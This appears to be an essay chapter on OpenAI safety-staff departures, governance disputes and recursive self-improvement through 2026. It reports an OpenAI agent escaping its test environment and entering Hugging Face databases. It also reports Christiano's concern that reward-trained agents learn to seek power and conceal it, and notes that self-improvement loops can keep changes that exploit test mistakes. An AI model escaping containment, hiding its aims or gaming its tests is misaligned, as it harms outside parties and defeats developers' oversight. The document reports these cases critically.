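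*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. The group, which included Kokotajlo and Saunders, argued that the nonprofit's control of the company was essential to the mission and that OpenAI should not be allowed to give it up. A nonprofit that only owned shares might become very rich and fund good causes, but it could not stop the company from releasing a model the nonprofit thought dangerous.

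One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added his own declaration. He and Weng had co-written the 2022 paper on detecting harmful content, and he now worked at Anthropic. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. He described OpenAI's charter, its published commitments on AGI, as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His declaration resembles the LessWrong comment that Ngo probably wrote a few months earlier, but it can't be read as Ngo's opinion of Altman.

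OpenAI answered that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same". It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as investors' returns. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had the same structure. The comparison was fair, but it didn't answer the objection, because the nonprofit could continue to exist with the same mission and still lose control.

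The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to admit the brief but did not find that the former employees were wrong. She was deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims, and she wrote that the brief's factual assertions did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage a court generally considers whether a claim would succeed if the allegations were true, so new evidence about what OpenAI had told its staff was of little use. She had accepted a brief on a similar question from the advocacy group Encode when she was considering whether to halt the restructuring temporarily, so the timing may have mattered more than the content.

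OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 with the nonprofit still in control, which was what the twelve former employees had most wanted. Musk's lawsuit went ahead without their brief.

The brief was much more specific than Ngo's resignation message. In it, he took a side on how OpenAI should be governed, despite his broader doubts about safety work.

### Campbell and Adler

Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, who also joined the brief, had left OpenAI at about the same time as Ngo. Campbell had joined in 2021 to help set safety policies for OpenAI's developer API, and later worked closely with Brundage. In a farewell message on Slack, she wrote that after Brundage left and the AGI Readiness team ended, she could pursue the mission more effectively outside the company.

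Her work had included tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents, and whether AI systems might be sentient. She thanked OpenAI for supporting such "slightly weird" policy research but no longer saw a place for it there. She could have moved to another team, but she did not consider that a substitute for the work she had been doing. Some of the past year's changes had also unsettled her, and she reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to "build AGI".

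Adler had led safety research for product launches and more speculative future systems. He left late in 2024 after four years and announced his departure on 27 January 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" because no company knew how to align AGI, and racing made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. He said that even a company that wanted to be careful would have to speed up if its rivals cut corners. He hoped the companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

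If Adler was right, replacing OpenAI's leadership would not have solved the problem, since new leaders would face the same competitors. In the news that day, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a cheap model that seemed to rival the best American ones, and Altman responded that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. His response shows that a competitor affected OpenAI's schedule, though not that OpenAI cut any safety testing.

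### Who ran safety after Weng?

By April 2025, Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had both succeeded Madry at Preparedness, were no longer in charge of it. Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, after years of management had taken him away from writing code. He had made the change about three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had not announced it.

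OpenAI said it had divided the preparedness work among several teams. Decisions about risk now went through its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The committee's leadership would rotate every year. A committee can preserve knowledge when members leave, which was useful at a company that kept losing safety leaders, but it can also make it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible. The rules OpenAI published that month did not name the committee's members.

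Turnover had also affected the board's safety and security committee, which included five staff members when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Less than a year later, only Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, were still in similar jobs. Weng and Schulman had left the company, and Madry was working on AI reasoning.

Safety Systems was more stable. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng and ran the team until July 2026, when he told staff he was leaving. Zeff reported in WIRED that this followed a reorganisation meant to integrate safety with research. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Glaese's role newly created, but Weng had held the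 same title in 2024.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted the safety teams to have a say earlier, while OpenAI was still making the main decisions about a model. This makes sense, because a problem found during training is easier to fix than one found a week before launch. But the executive responsible for raising safety objections also becomes responsible for research, so her objections may delay her own work. How well the arrangement works depends on whether she can stop a release, and on whether anyone outside research would hear about a dispute.

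Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but not necessarily because of it. Several others left around the same time. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, announced his departure that week after nine years of safety research at OpenAI. Agarwal also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

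### Weng's return

In the same month that Heidecke announced his departure, OpenAI rehired Weng in a different job. Since leaving OpenAI, she had worked at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she founded with Murati and others. Schulman also joined the startup. By May 2026, 13 of its 42 founding members had left, including three of its six cofounders, The Next Web reported in *She left the AI race over her health*.

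Weng left the startup on Tuesday 28 July 2026 because of her health. She was the fourth cofounder to leave. She had considered a narrower role there but decided it would not suit her, and said she wanted more predictable work with clearer limits. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that Wednesday that she was coming back, although the article's headline puts the gap after her departure at two days.

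Her new job was to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to design, train and test their own successors. The Next Web found it ironic that someone who wanted a calmer job had chosen one of the most contested problems in the field. But a researcher at a large company can work on a very consequential problem without also having to worry about hiring, money and the next release, as a cofounder does.

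#### Improving the software around a model

Weng had written about the subject a few weeks earlier in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), a post dated 4 July about harnesses, the software that turns a language model into an agent. On its own, a model only reads and produces text. To fix a bug in a large program, it needs a harness that shows it the relevant files, runs its commands, returns the results and lets it try again.

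Weng describes three common designs, with coding agents as her main example. The first automates a workflow, such as planning a change, making it and testing it. In the second, an agent working for hours can save notes in files and return to them later, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In the third, an agent gives parts of a task to other agents, or runs a long computation in the background while it does something else.

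Weng's survey of 35 papers concentrates on AI self-improvement through changes to the harness, according to NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*. People usually imagine self-improvement as an AI changing its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In a simple version of the harness approach, an agent attempts a set of tasks, and a model analyzes the failures and proposes a change to the agent's instructions or code. The system runs the tasks again and keeps the change if the results improve. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and people can read the change and undo it.

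The method becomes recursive when the improved agent helps with the next round of improvements or with building a better model. A harness can't make up for everything the model inside it can't do. The method also needs a good test, because the system may keep a change that raises the agent's score by exploiting a mistake in the test. Ngo's paper on deep learning described a similar problem in training.

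A model that learned to plan well and manage its own notes would need less software to help it, so one could object that better models will make all this work unnecessary. Weng expects models to absorb many of these improvements but argues that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear". That seems right, at least for as long as people want to decide what an AI system works on, because even a very capable agent has to find out what its users want.

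The post shows that Weng was interested in recursive self-improvement before she returned to OpenAI, but it doesn't describe her role there. It isn't clear whether OpenAI hired her to speed up the work, to make it safer, or both.

#### Does the return change the meaning of her exit?

Weng's return to OpenAI in 2026 is arguably a reason to take her farewell note at face value. If she had left in 2024 because she thought the company was reckless, her return would be surprising, since Altman was still in charge and she would be helping with work that could make AI progress much faster. She also had experience, a reputation and presumably other offers.

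But more than a year and a half had passed, and people's reasons for joining a company need not match their reasons for leaving it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading AI companies as a closely connected network in which researchers move around for money, computing power, influence and the freedom to pursue their own ideas. Some also worry that AI will soon automate enough of their work to reduce their bargaining power. Weng could have had serious doubts in 2024 and still decided in 2026 that OpenAI offered the best job. She might even have returned because of those doubts, if she thought someone with her background could do the most good by working on what was most dangerous.

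Her return is good evidence that she had not broken with OpenAI permanently. It is much weaker evidence of what she thought of its leadership in November 2024, because in her known comments about the new job she doesn't discuss why she left the old one.

### Christiano joins the board

Six weeks later, in September 2026, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, partly because he was afraid of recursive self-improvement. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, also joined the board's safety and security committee.

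In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he thought the danger was now urgent. Once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, each advance produces more and better automated researchers, who can make further advances. A shortage of computing power could slow this feedback loop, as could the tendency for each discovery to be harder than the last. Christiano thought the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both.

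In that case, six months of fully automated research could produce more progress in AI algorithms than the previous nine years or so. He believed this would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano's estimate was several months to several years.

His other concern was that companies train agents by rewarding them for success, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing if that earns more reward. Christiano, a new director of OpenAI, publicly put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, to late 2029. He stressed that these were subjective estimates and did not come from a precise model.

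He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wanted people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce the danger considerably, including by slowing down if necessary.

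Ngo had doubted in 2024 that people could reliably help AGI go well, and chose to work independently. Christiano was at least as worried but chose a role inside OpenAI. He would help oversee the executives, whom Ngo could only advise as a researcher. How much influence this gives Christiano depends on how the board uses its powers. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had formal authority over him, but it was not enough to keep him out.

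### Robinson's resignation

Less than a month after Christiano's appointment, David Robinson announced that he had resigned from OpenAI's safety team. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, led its transparency work and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Some coverage called him the company's safety lead, which could wrongly suggest that he had Weng's old job.

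Robinson set out his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but that its failures were becoming more serious as its models became more capable. He said his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but the company moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care.

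His main example was an incident that summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped onto the internet during testing and got into databases belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He wrote that a company where this could happen was "no place to grow artificial minds" that might be smarter than people, as quoted in LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). He thought new rules and laws would not be enough without a change in Silicon Valley's culture, including its admiration for "perpetual sprints".

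He recommended that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow, careful planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. An AI company can't simply copy a plant's procedures, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a new AI model might behave. But that is hardly a reason to be less careful, and some of the lessons, such as not relying on a single safeguard, don't require a complete understanding of the model.

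Unlike Weng and Ngo, Robinson made his objections clear. His criticism was similar to Leike's in 2024, but he could cite a recent accident, and he had spent years writing the documents in which OpenAI explained the risks of its models to the public.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin noted that OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

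The cancelled launch is evidence that safety tests could overrule a release schedule at OpenAI. It only partly answers Robinson, because the agent reached Hugging Face during testing, before any decision about release. The promise of better security inside the company addresses his complaint more directly, but outsiders would find that much harder to check than whether a model has gone on sale.
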